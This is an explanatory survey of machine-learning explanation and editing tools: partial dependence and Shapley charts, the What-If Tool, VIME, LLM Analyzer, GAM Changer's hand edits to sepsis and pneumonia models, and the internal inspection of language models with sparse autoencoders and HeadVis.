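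Correlation between variables distorts partial dependence curves more for some models than for others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a set of these curves as a predictor and measures how much it improves when each curve can be stretched or shrunk. This rescaling should not help if the variables are independent. On synthetic data, it improved the predictor by 1–2% at a correlation of 0.30 and by 4–59% at 0.85. Part of this range may arise because a model made of decision trees can only return values it learned from real cases, which keeps its curves close to the right scale, whereas other models can produce extreme predictions, as the loan model does. The paper suggests this explanation but did not test it directly.

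### Shapley-value charts

While a partial dependence curve describes one variable across many people, a Shapley-value chart divides the model's prediction for one person among all the variables. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team.

How much each feature changes the pneumonia patient's risk depends on the order in which the features are added, so the division needs a rule. With the intercept alone, the risk is 11.9%. Adding the age contribution first raises it to 18.2%, and adding asthma then lowers it to 14.2%. In the other order, asthma lowers the risk to 9.1% and age then raises it to 14.2%. Age therefore adds either 6.3 or 5.1 percentage points. A feature's Shapley value is the average change over the possible orders, which is 5.7 points for age and −3.4 points for asthma. These sum to 2.3 points, the difference between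 11.9% and 14.2%.

Most models require a value for every input, so the software cannot leave a variable out. Instead, it commonly fills the gap with values from other records and averages the predictions. This can again create records that match no real person. It is also slow, because the number of possible combinations of variables doubles with each added variable and passes a million at 20. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of the combinations, while a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute SHAP values efficiently.

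In recent tools, such charts appear when the user clicks on a case. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, which trains several models and picks the most accurate. The user can then see either a LIME explanation or a Shapley "force plot" for any point on SAInT's chart. The force plot puts the variables that raise the prediction on the left and those that lower it on the right.

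The model in Schuler's demonstration predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and its explanations differ on how much sex matters. LIME's explanations for a 19-year-old man in third class who died and a 17-year-old woman in first class who survived give most weight to class and sex. SAInT's analysis of the model as a whole ranks sex below class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. This may be partly because SAInT splits sex into separate female and male columns, and an analysis that varies each column by itself can produce passengers who are both or neither.

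*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) is designed to show such disagreements. Its interface displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for one random forest (a large collection of decision trees), each as a grid coloured by how strongly a range of values pushes the prediction up or down. Squares on top of the colours show how many of the model's own decision rules mention each range. Three specialists found the display useful for spotting influential variables and for not trusting predictions too readily, although the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the attributions. When the methods disagree, users can see that at least one chart needs a second look, but not which chart is right.

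### Editing a case in the What-If Tool

In all the charts so far, the software chose how to alter the records, but users can also make these choices by hand. The What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues built at Google, lets users do this with only a trained model and a sample of data. It ran inside TensorBoard and in data scientists' coding notebooks.

The main demonstration uses census records and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user selects one person, whom the network scores at 0.336, and changes their capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, which raises the score to 0.991. The user then asks for the most similar person whom the network places above $50,000, and the tool returns someone with no capital gains. A chart of the network's output across the whole range of capital gains explains both results. The network has learned that small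 gains are a sign of low income and large ones a sign of high income, while zero, the value in 90% of the records, is weak evidence either way.

Researchers call a similar record with a different prediction a counterfactual. To find one, the What-If Tool measures the distance between two records by adding up their differences on every input variable. For a numeric variable, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the variable's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For a categorical variable, the difference is zero if the two values match, and otherwise it is the probability that two randomly chosen records would have the same value.

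The refused loan applicant from the first section had debts at 40% of income, one year in the job and a score of −0.6. Suppose the standard deviations in the bank's records are 10 percentage points for debts and 4 years for time in the job, and that two approved applicants have values close to the refused applicant's.

| Approved applicant | Debts | Years in job | Score | Distance from the refused applicant |
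|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 39% | 3 | 0.3 | 1/10 + 2/4 = 0.6 |
| Q | 33% | 1 | 0.1 | 7/10 + 0/4 = 0.7 |

P is the nearest counterfactual, and the tool would highlight two more years in the job as the main difference. This is nearly useless as advice because the applicant needs the loan now and can only wait for those years to pass. Paying off debts, the change implied by the comparison with Q, may be possible within months. The distance formula does not account for which changes a person can make, how long they take or what they cost. In the census example, one of the differences between the selected person and the counterfactual was a lower age.

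The ranking also depends on who else is in the dataset. If the other applicants' time in the job varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, P's distance would rise to 0.9 and Q would become the nearest. A counterfactual also doesn't show that changing an input would have any effect in the real world. Giving up a small capital gain might raise the network's score, but it would not raise anybody's income. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) also warns that hidden assumptions about what people can act on make counterfactual explanations misleading.

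A case study reported by Wexler and colleagues shows how the distance formula can affect a finding. Students at MIT trained a model on more than 150,000 records of street stops by the Boston police to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person stopped. For many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, time and officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than the age, gender or race of the person stopped. The changes in prediction were real, but two random records from a large force seldom share an officer, so the formula counts a change of officer as a tiny difference, which would be 0.002 with 500 equally active officers. Counterfactuals with a different officer therefore rank as nearest even if other variables influence the model as much.

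The other two case studies concern bugs. A researcher examining a model already in use noticed that the chart for one variable was flat for every case. A fault in the surrounding code was keeping the variable, which should have mattered, from reaching the model. A software engineer compared two models that predict a health measurement and saw that one nearly always gave higher values. The code that prepared that model's data had swapped the first and last measurements. The error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same swap. These cases are good examples of what probing can find, but the tool's makers selected them as successes, and nobody recorded how often users found nothing or misread a chart.

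### Moving the decision threshold

The What-If Tool also lets the user set the threshold that turns a model's scores into decisions, and choose a different one for each group. Suppose a bank's model scores four applicants in one group at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four in another at 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With a single threshold of 0.55, the bank approves three applicants from the first group and one from the second. With thresholds of 0.65 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, it approves two from each, which satisfies a standard called demographic parity. But it then refuses an applicant who scored 0.6 and approves one who scored 0.5.

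The software can find such thresholds automatically for several definitions of fairness, or for a chosen "cost ratio" between wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In the census data, demographic parity between the sexes requires a higher threshold for men than for women. Changing the thresholds leaves the model's parameters the same, so it is neither steering nor editing, and it cannot correct a score that is wrong for an individual.

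At first, moving a threshold in this part of the tool immediately rearranged all the points on the screen, which designers usually regard as good practice. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the team replaced the points with tables of errors and simple curves that stay in place.

The What-If Tool dates from 2018 and Gamut from 2019. Both are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still compare later work with them. Gamut was a research tool, not a product. The What-If Tool was open-source software that depended on the machine learning libraries of its time, so a team that wants to use it should first check that the code is still maintained and works with current libraries.

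### Models that predict sequences

The What-If Tool treats each case as a single row of data, but some models predict what happens step by step, such as how a car moves through a junction. *VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for such models. It draws a Sankey diagram, in which bands run from left to right between the possible values at each step, and wider bands represent more sequences. Users can click on a value to keep only the sequences that pass through it, group values together, or zoom in on a few steps. A second tab applies the same filters to the real data.

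Comparing the two tabs revealed a flaw in a model of driving. The model gave a 2.9% chance that a car would slow from over 50 miles per hour to a complete stop within two seconds, which is physically impossible. The data tab had only 15 sequences in which a car stopped at that point, and VIME showed a warning that the sample was too small. The model had apparently filled this gap in the data with impossible transitions.

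Fourteen people compared VIME with the What-If Tool, which the team had adapted by adding predictions and Shapley values for each step. All were university students recruited through a mailing list for graduate students in computer science, though the paper calls them machine learning experts. Six worked on the driving model and eight on a model that forecasts how well people with multiple sclerosis will function at the end of the day. Everyone rebuilt a set scenario in both tools and then chose one of the tools for free exploration. Twelve chose VIME, and one of the other two switched to it partway through.

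With the What-If Tool, participants struggled to follow more than two variables at once. They had to set up their scenario again each time they switched charts, and the charts could conflict. One participant saw high Shapley values for age and type of multiple sclerosis, but the partial dependence chart showed otherwise. VIME was worse for looking at a single case because users had to add filters until only one sequence was left.

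Participants clearly preferred VIME, but the comparison gave it an advantage. The rival tool was designed for a different kind of model, and VIME's own team adapted it. The study did not count errors, so it does not show whether participants reached more correct conclusions with VIME. Task times did not differ noticeably, but this means little because every participant had a fixed amount of time.

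### Counterfactuals for language models

Text has no columns to edit, so the simplest probe is to delete one word at a time and see how the output changes. But deleting "in" from "pain in the neck" leaves a phrase nobody would write, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats normal sentences. Edits to tabular data can cause the same problem, for example by creating a 25-year-old with 45 years of experience.

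Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors Through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, describe a system called LLM Analyzer that removes whole phrases instead. It works as follows:

1. A parser finds the grammatical structure of the text, and the software joins words that cannot stand without each other, such as "in" and "the neck".
2. The user merges phrases that do not need separate testing, or supplies replacements for others.
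3. The user defines the outcome to watch for, such as whether the answer contains the name of a certain drug.
4. The software generates many altered versions of the text and sends each to the language model five times, because the answers vary from one run to the next.
5. A table shows which phrases each version contains and how often it produced the outcome. Colours in the header give each phrase's attribution, which KernelSHAP computes.

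Here "counterfactual" means any altered version, whether or not the answer changes. On 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news, the method produced about 46 versions per sentence, and 97.2% of them introduced no new grammatical errors. A grammatical sentence can still be odd or leave out a fact that any doctor would mention.

The paper's worked example is an exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary tract infection, which GPT-3.5 answered correctly with the drug nitrofurantoin. An imagined trainee doctor cuts the text from 26 phrases to 14 and finds that "burning upon urination" is among the phrases with the most influence. Grouping versions of the question by the key facts shows that the answer is usually right when the symptom and the stage of pregnancy are both present. But in 20 versions, the model chose the drug less than half the time even though both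 were present. The trainee then changes "22 weeks" to "38 weeks", when the drug is no longer suitable. The model mostly stops recommending it, but not always. The attributions alone would not have exposed that risk, because finding it required a replacement chosen by someone who knew when the drug is unsafe.

In the user study, eight people spent up to 20 minutes working out why GPT-3.5 had answered a question as it did. All of them began with the coloured attributions, and nearly all filtered the table to find small changes that altered the answer. One found that removing two seemingly irrelevant phrases made the model answer wrongly. On a five-point scale, they rated the system 4.62 for exploring "what if" questions, but 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer and 3.50 for their confidence in using it. Several had trouble with the Shapley values or the layout of the table, and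 many went back to reading the altered sentences directly. Six researchers who tried the system in interviews also liked the combination of scores and concrete examples.

The study had no comparison tool and asked for opinions, so the ratings show that people liked probing with LLM Analyzer, but not whether they understood the model better afterwards. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, though the method can be applied to current models because it needs only their answers. Cheng and colleagues point out that it suits questions with a definite answer. The outcome to watch for is much harder to define for an essay or a long chain of reasoning.

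Researchers have since begun to automate this kind of probing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual experiments at scale in *Would this change your answer?* to test explanations of language models' behaviour, and suggest using the results to train and evaluate explanation methods. Automation can test far more alterations than a person working through a table of phrases, but someone still has to know which changes ought to matter, as the trainee doctor did.

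## Editing an additive model by hand

Probing can show that a model has learned something wrong, but repairing it usually means changing the data and retraining. GAM Changer lets the user repair the model on the chart. Wang and colleagues, who include physicians and computer scientists, built it to work with InterpretML, an open-source library that trains generalised additive models (GAMs). GAM Changer is the clearest example of visual editing because the chart shows the numbers that the model adds up, so changing the chart changes the model.

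### Why one curve can change by itself

InterpretML stores a shape function as a list of scores. It divides the range of a variable such as age into bins and learns one score per bin, so the plotted curve is a series of steps. An edit replaces some of these scores.

Suppose an editor adds an amount *d* to the score of one bin. For every case in that bin,

g(new prediction) = g(old prediction) + d

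and for all other cases nothing changes. The other shape functions do not appear in the equation, so the editor can leave them alone. In a neural network, the effect of changing one parameter usually depends on the values of many other inputs.

For the pneumonia patient from the previous section, deleting the asthma term of −0.3 raises the sum from −1.8 to −1.5 and the risk from 14.2% to 18.2%. For a sicker asthmatic patient whose sum was 0, the same edit raises the risk from 50% to 57.4%. Both sums rise by 0.3, but the risks rise by different amounts because the link function is nonlinear.

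GAM Changer centres each curve to average zero over the training data, so a score of zero means average risk. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the tool, describes deleting the asthma bar from the real pneumonia model, which moves its score from −0.2 to 0. But patients without asthma keep the small positive score that balanced the −0.2, so asthma still looks slightly protective.

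Terms for pairs of variables further complicate editing. The models in both clinical sessions had ten such terms. If one of them combined asthma with age, deleting the asthma bar would leave the part of asthma's effect in that term unchanged. The user can check the pair terms' charts for any remaining effect.

### The editing tools

The user draws a box around part of a curve, and a toolbar appears. The table shows how the main tools change four bins of equal width, with scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.60 and containing 100, 50, 50 and 100 cases.

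| Tool | Effect on the selected bins | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | Moves them up or down together, here by 0.10 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70 |
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line from the first to the last | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Align left | Copies the first score to the rest | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Align to average | Gives all of them the average, weighted by cases | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 |
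| Delete | Sets them to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Make monotone (rising) | Removes every fall with the least possible change | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.60 |

The monotone tool uses a method called isotonic regression. If bin *i* has the old score sᵢ and contains nᵢ cases, the method looks for new scores mᵢ that never fall from one bin to the next and that make the sum of nᵢ(mᵢ − sᵢ)² as small as possible. In the example:

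1. The score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, which is allowed.
2. It then falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The method merges these two bins and gives both their weighted average, (50 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.35.
3. The scores are now 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60. They never fall, so the method stops.

Merging two bins can lead to further merges. If the third bin had 150 cases instead of 50, the merged score for the second and third bins would be 0.275. This is below the first bin's 0.30, so the method would merge all three bins at 0.283.

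Interpolation also produces a rising curve here, but it raises the average score of the 300 cases from 0.417 to 0.45, while the monotone tool leaves the average unchanged. Interpolation also ignores how many cases each bin contains, so it changes a score based on thousands of patients as readily as one based on five.

### Guards against harmful edits

The user loads a sample of cases along with the model, and the tool recalculates the model's performance on them after every edit. For a yes-or-no prediction, it shows the counts of right and wrong answers, the accuracy and the AUC, the ranking measure from the earlier sections. Users can see these figures for all cases, for the cases in the selected bins, or for a subgroup such as women. The narrower views matter because an edit that affects few cases barely changes the overall figures. For example, an edit that affects 28 of 5,000 cases can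 lower overall accuracy by at most 0.0056, which happens if all 28 predictions go from right to wrong.

The sample may come from the training data, as it did in both clinical sessions. A model tends to be more accurate on cases it was trained on than on new ones, so a small drop in accuracy after an edit may only mean that the edit removed a pattern peculiar to the training cases.

A second panel shows who the edit affects. For each variable, it overlays a histogram of the selected cases on a histogram of the training data, and lists the variables with the largest differences first. The difference is the square root of the summed squared gaps between the two sets of bin frequencies. If half of all patients are women but three quarters of the selected ones are, the gap is 0.25 for both women and men, and the difference is 0.35.

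This formula has a weakness that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. If an edit affects only the older half of the patients, the difference for age is 0.71 when the model divides age into two bins, but 0.10 when it uses 100 equally filled bins. A finely divided variable can therefore rank lower even though the edit affects its values just as unevenly. The tool ranks continuous and categorical variables separately, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

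The tool also keeps an edit history modelled on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each entry records an edit's time and identifier, along with a message where users can explain why they made it. Users can undo an edit, return to an earlier version, or discard entries. Before saving, they must review and confirm every edit. The saved file contains the history and the new scores, and InterpretML provides a command that applies the edits to a copy of the original model.

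Wang and colleagues admit that none of this prevents a user from adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose. The guards help careful users notice side effects, but they are much less useful against someone who wants those effects.

### Editing a sepsis model

One of the physicians on the team had trained a model to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Being treated for sepsis is not quite the same as having it. The training data were the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865. The physician edited the model while discussing it with three researchers on a video call.

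The curve for temperature was U-shaped, as it should be, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of sepsis. But it had a peak at 96°F (35.6°C), and there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician interpolated across the peak.

The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors often give such children fever medicine and wait to see whether it works, so treatment for sepsis starts too late for the model to count it. A doctor who relied on the model might then think these children were healthier than they were. The physician flattened the dip and used the monotone tool to remove several smaller ones at higher temperatures. The physician said a child could die because the score fell into one of those dips and the model raised no alarm.

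In the breathing rate curve, risk fluctuated where it should only have risen, and the team considered fixing this with interpolation or the monotone tool. Interpolation would have turned that stretch into a straight slope, but it would also have removed a plateau covering rates typical of children with mild to moderate lung conditions such as bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. The monotone tool removed the fluctuations and kept the plateau.

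The predicted risk peaked when blood pressure was 15 units below the normal value for the child's age, then fell as pressure dropped further. Only 19 of the 5,000 sampled children were more than 20 units below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician still raised the risk for everyone below −15 to the level at that point, because a false alarm from a faulty reading seemed better than a missed case. An abrupt rise in risk at high blood pressure probably also came from errors, but the physician left it alone for the same reason.

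These explanations are sensible and show how much the physician's knowledge of hospital routine contributed. However, the paper doesn't report the edited model's AUC or how many more children the model would have flagged. Extra alarms are a problem in an emergency department because staff may start to ignore them.

### Editing the pneumonia model

The second session used the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues had analysed. The model had an AUC of 0.853. This time a machine learning researcher operated the tool while a physician and two other researchers advised.

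The predicted risk of death dropped suddenly at age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. There were few patients that old, and people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians did not want the model to deny these patients care without good evidence that they were at lower risk, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients.

The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 sampled patients and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. Those two errors account for the entire 0.0004 drop in accuracy that the tool reported. The histograms showed the side effect mentioned earlier, that women were overrepresented among the affected patients. With this edit, more women would get extra care, but an edit that lowered the risk score of the very old would also have disproportionately affected women.

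The team also smoothed the jump at age 86 that Caruana and colleagues had noticed, where a single year added 4.89 percentage points to the risk. Interpolating from 81 to 87 makes the curve more plausible but does not show whether the jump was noise or reflected a real practice. Finally, the team set the effect of asthma to zero, which Wang and colleagues call cautious because asthmatic patients may well be at higher risk than average.

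The 2021 paper presents the same edits, with the same figures, as a "hypothetical usage scenario". The figures come from a real model and real patients, so they are still informative about what the edits do. But the session is better read as a demonstration by the tool's makers than as evidence of what physicians would find and change on their own.

### Seven data scientists and a loan model

To see how other people would use the tool, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the InterpretML library's message board. All had built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each had an eight-minute introduction and then edited a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans, while thinking aloud. The whole session took about an hour.

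All seven participants had found implausible patterns in their own models, and most already had ways of removing them. One dropped variables whose curves looked wrong to domain experts. Another trained many models with different settings and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. A third had written software that smoothed curves automatically, and found that this made the deployed models more accurate. Two had to remove odd patterns so that the reasons in refusal notices would make sense to applicants.

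On seven-point scales, the participants gave the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. Their favourite features were deleting effects and making curves monotone. Several expected the history to help with documentation for auditors, or the charts to help in discussions with colleagues who do not program.

Participants disagreed about one of the suggested edits to the loan model. The score for repaying rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The suggested edit was to raise the low scores at the start. Five participants thought the low scores made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised them anyway. One wanted a monotone curve and expected other variables, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience. The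 other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third declined to make the edit without asking a finance expert, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps.

The participants also disagreed about whether to edit models at all. One considered it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another liked the tool but worried that anyone could use it to add whatever relationship they wanted.

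The study supports the claim that people who already use GAMs can learn the tool quickly and have uses for it. But the volunteers came from the library's own message board and were likely to be sympathetic. The task list also told them which patterns to change, so the study could not show whether they would have found these patterns unaided. The team chose lending because it required no specialist knowledge, so the study did not test the tool with the physicians and other domain experts for whom it was partly designed. Nobody checked whether the edits improved the model, which would probably have been hard to do with the available data.

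### Why accuracy cannot certify a corrective edit

In the earlier invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients died after intensive care and 25% would have died at home. The model predicts a risk *r* for everyone in the group, and the actual death rate is *p*. If an outcome counts as 1 for death and 0 for survival, the average squared error of the predictions is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part is the same for every model. The second is zero only if the model predicts the death rate in the test data.

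| Prediction for the group | Error on the records (5% die) | Error if the patients go home (25% die) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, before the edit | 0.0475 | 0.2275 |
| 25%, after the edit | 0.0875 | 0.1875 |

The correct edit increases the error on the records by 0.04, but it would reduce the error by the same amount if the hospital sent these patients home.

The penalty depends only on how far the prediction moves from the records. If 5% of another group die whether or not they receive intensive care, raising their predicted risk to 25% would be a mistake, but it would add the same penalty of 0.04. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether an edit corrects the model or damages it. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, writing that accuracy on the training and test sets is "a secondary metric" and that the real test is how an edited model performs in its intended use.

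The evidence an editor needs depends on the reason for the edit, and the two sessions and the user study contain several different reasons.

| Reason for the edit | Example | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is noise | The peak in sepsis risk at 96°F | Better accuracy on new cases |
| The records reflect a practice that the model's use would change | Low pneumonia risk with asthma | Records of who received which treatment, or outcomes where the practice differed |
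| One kind of mistake is worse than the other | High sepsis risk for doubtful blood pressure readings | An agreed view of the relative costs, and a count of the extra alarms |
| The pattern is unacceptable even if it is true | A lower score for applicants without debts | A law or policy, and an estimate of what it costs the lender |

Accuracy is a fair test for the first row, because an editor who calls a bump noise is predicting that it will be absent from new data, and that prediction can be wrong. For the other rows, accuracy is useful mainly for detecting mistakes, such as an edit meant for 28 patients that changes the figures for thousands.

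An independent project shows a more disciplined way of deciding what to edit. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an InterpretML model on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer first agreed on what would count as a problem, then went through the model's terms one by one. They removed those with serious problems but did not redraw any.

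The finished model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 curves, so the inspection apparently reduced performance very little. This does not show that the removed terms were harmful. But criteria agreed in advance make it harder to justify an edit after the fact, and a second physician can object to it.

The team also tested the model on records from an American hospital, where its AUC was 0.760, but they retrained it there first. The result therefore supports the choice of variables but provides little of the outside evidence needed for edits to the original curves. Even without retraining, testing at a second hospital can expose a bias only if that hospital treats patients differently from the first.

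### Objections and replies

People who edit a model may be wrong. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study for a rule-editing system, in which 14 university students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Although the students could see how accurate their rules were and had more accurate rules to start from, most preferred rules that made sense to them. They also found it hard to choose the exact values at which a rule should apply.

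The students were not experts in these subjects, so the result does not transfer directly to physicians. But it shows that people can see the loss of accuracy and still prefer the explanation they find plausible. Whether that is a fault depends on the data, and a physician editing the asthma term has to make the same choice.

In CoExplain, the system that came out of this study, the user writes the rules, and the software converts them into a neural network and adjusts the thresholds by training. In a test with 43 people, those who could edit the model understood it better than those who could only read its explanations, and CoExplain's users needed fewer edits and less time than people editing unaided. The monotone tool in GAM Changer works similarly, in that the user chooses the direction of the curve and the data determine its height. This approach protects against poor guesses about numbers,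 but if the data are biased, it also lets some of the bias back in.

Another reply starts from the fact that many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates this set, known as the Rashomon set, and lets experts change curves while staying inside it, so performance barely drops. This suits cases in which the data are consistent with several shapes for a curve. It doesn't work when a biased pattern affects many patients, because the correct model then does noticeably worse on the records and so lies outside the set.

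Correlated variables cause a different problem, because the model adds their curves separately but learned them together. In an invented example, a model gives −0.3 for asthma and −0.2 for having an inhaler, and nearly all asthmatic patients have one. Deleting the asthma term still leaves patients with both at −0.2, so part of the false protective effect remains. Deletion can also create an error in the opposite direction. If the two scores were −0.6 and +0.5, patients with both would score only 0.1 below patients with neither, and deleting the asthma term would put them 0.5 above.

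Retraining without asthma is no safer, since the inhaler variable can take over its effect. The same can happen if developers constrain the model during training, for example so that risk never falls as age rises. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page warns that training may compensate through a correlated variable, which hides the violation. It therefore recommends making curves monotone after training. It adds that this leaves pair terms unchanged, so anyone who needs predictions to be monotone in a variable should exclude the pairs that contain it.

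Constraints during training still have advantages over manual edits. The developer has to write them down before seeing the finished curve, and they apply again every time the model is retrained, whereas someone has to repeat a manual edit. They suit a fixed policy, such as never penalising a longer record of repayment, but a developer can't write one for an unforeseen pattern until someone has seen the curve.

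A company can edit a model to make it look better. One participant in the user study said lenders want a model that is easy to explain when refused applicants call. A bank could smooth an embarrassing curve while a correlated variable or a pair term continued to produce the same refusals. GAMs are less open to this than other models in one respect. Editing the chart changes the real calculation, so a reason taken from the edited curve is true. To check whether an edit affected applicants, an auditor needs the original model, all the terms of the edited one and a count of the decisions that changed. The tool's history helps, but users write its messages themselves and can delete entries.

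### Developments since 2022

Wang and colleagues announced in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model and that they would monitor its performance. No report of either seems to have been published, so the most important evidence on corrective edits is still missing. Later research on sepsis in children has used other methods. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, which drew on data from emergency departments in five health systems, used logistic regression and boosted decision trees.

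*Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (2023) extends the idea to predicting electricity demand, using curves made of sloping segments instead of steps. *GAM Coach* (2023) is for the people affected by a model's decisions rather than those who build it, and helps them work out what they could do to get a different decision.

Safety CLI's *Gamchanger* page lists the latest release of GAM Changer as June 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to its code to October of that year. In GitHub's *Question* thread about explaining edited models, a user reported that a model could no longer make predictions after they added bins in GAM Changer, though changing only the scores worked. A maintainer of InterpretML added that the error bars on an edited curve no longer fairly represent how the model was built from the data. Narrow error bars around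 an edited curve are therefore not evidence for its new shape.

The InterpretML library is still active, with a new version released in March 2026 (InterpretML, 2026), and it now includes some editing commands. According to its *Releases* page, it added a command for making curves monotone in May 2023 and commands for removing and rescaling terms that August. In March 2024 it added constraints during training, though the page noted that editing afterwards was still preferable.

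These commands are for programmers. They cover deleting and making curves monotone, the two tools that the data scientists liked best, but interpolating or aligning scores requires custom code. They also lack the safeguards. A programmer who makes a curve monotone in one line sees no histogram of the people affected without writing code for it, and a physician who does not program again needs someone else to make the edit.

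## Inspecting the inside of a neural network

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input variable, so the curves are the obvious thing to display. A neural network has no equally obvious parts, so the designer of a tool for inspecting a language model has to choose between showing single neurons, larger components called attention heads, features that a second network extracts, and circuits that connect several of these. The choice affects what users can find, and researchers disagree about which is best.

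### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the model predicts the next token from the final version.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for that token and every earlier one it computes a list called a key. It multiplies the matching entries of the query and each key and adds the products, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the list of numbers that represents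 the current token. When a token's weight is large, researchers say the head "attends" from the current token to that one.

*Neurons* are in the other part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the residual stream.

Many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which makes neurons a less natural unit to display. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.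 If two neurons have activations of 1 and 1 for a cat, and 1 and −1 for a car, both neurons respond to both cats and cars, even though there are only two features for two neurons.

A *circuit* is a set of neurons, heads or features, together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations x at one point in the network, encodes them as a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs them:

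z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z1d1 + z2d2 + ... + zndn

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each zi is the strength of one feature, and di is that feature's decoder direction, the pattern of activations it stands for. W, b, c and the directions are parameters that training adjusts to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z1 + z2 + ... + zn)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the features, with λ setting the balance. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature activity smaller, with the same reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

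An invented example with two activations and three features shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. The decoder directions are (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed perfectly as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, or as 2 of the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the two-feature reconstruction and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The user then sees "French legal text", even if later layers of the network use the language and the subject separately. A sparse description is easier to read, but sparsity alone does not show that the network uses those features.

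Real dictionaries are much larger. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026), an update, lists an SAE with about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B.

### HeadVis

An attention head is harder to display than a neuron or a feature because it computes a weight for every pair of tokens. HeadVis, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, combines several views of the same head. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used it on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, in roughly this order:

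1. A scatter plot shows every head as a point. The user chooses what the axes and colours stand for, such as the head's layer or a score for some known behaviour, and picks a head with an extreme value.
2. A page of example texts shows the head's attention patterns. Colour marks the tokens from which it attends most strongly, and pointing at a token shows where it attends.
3. A principal component view reduces the head's queries, keys and outputs to the few dimensions in which they vary most. Separate clusters suggest that the head does several different jobs.
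4. For any pair of tokens, a table of attributions shows which pairs of features produced the attention score.

The last step works because a score multiplies a query by a key. If each token's residual stream is approximately a sum of features, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ (strength of f at the query token) × (strength of g at the key token) × (how well the head's weights match f with g)

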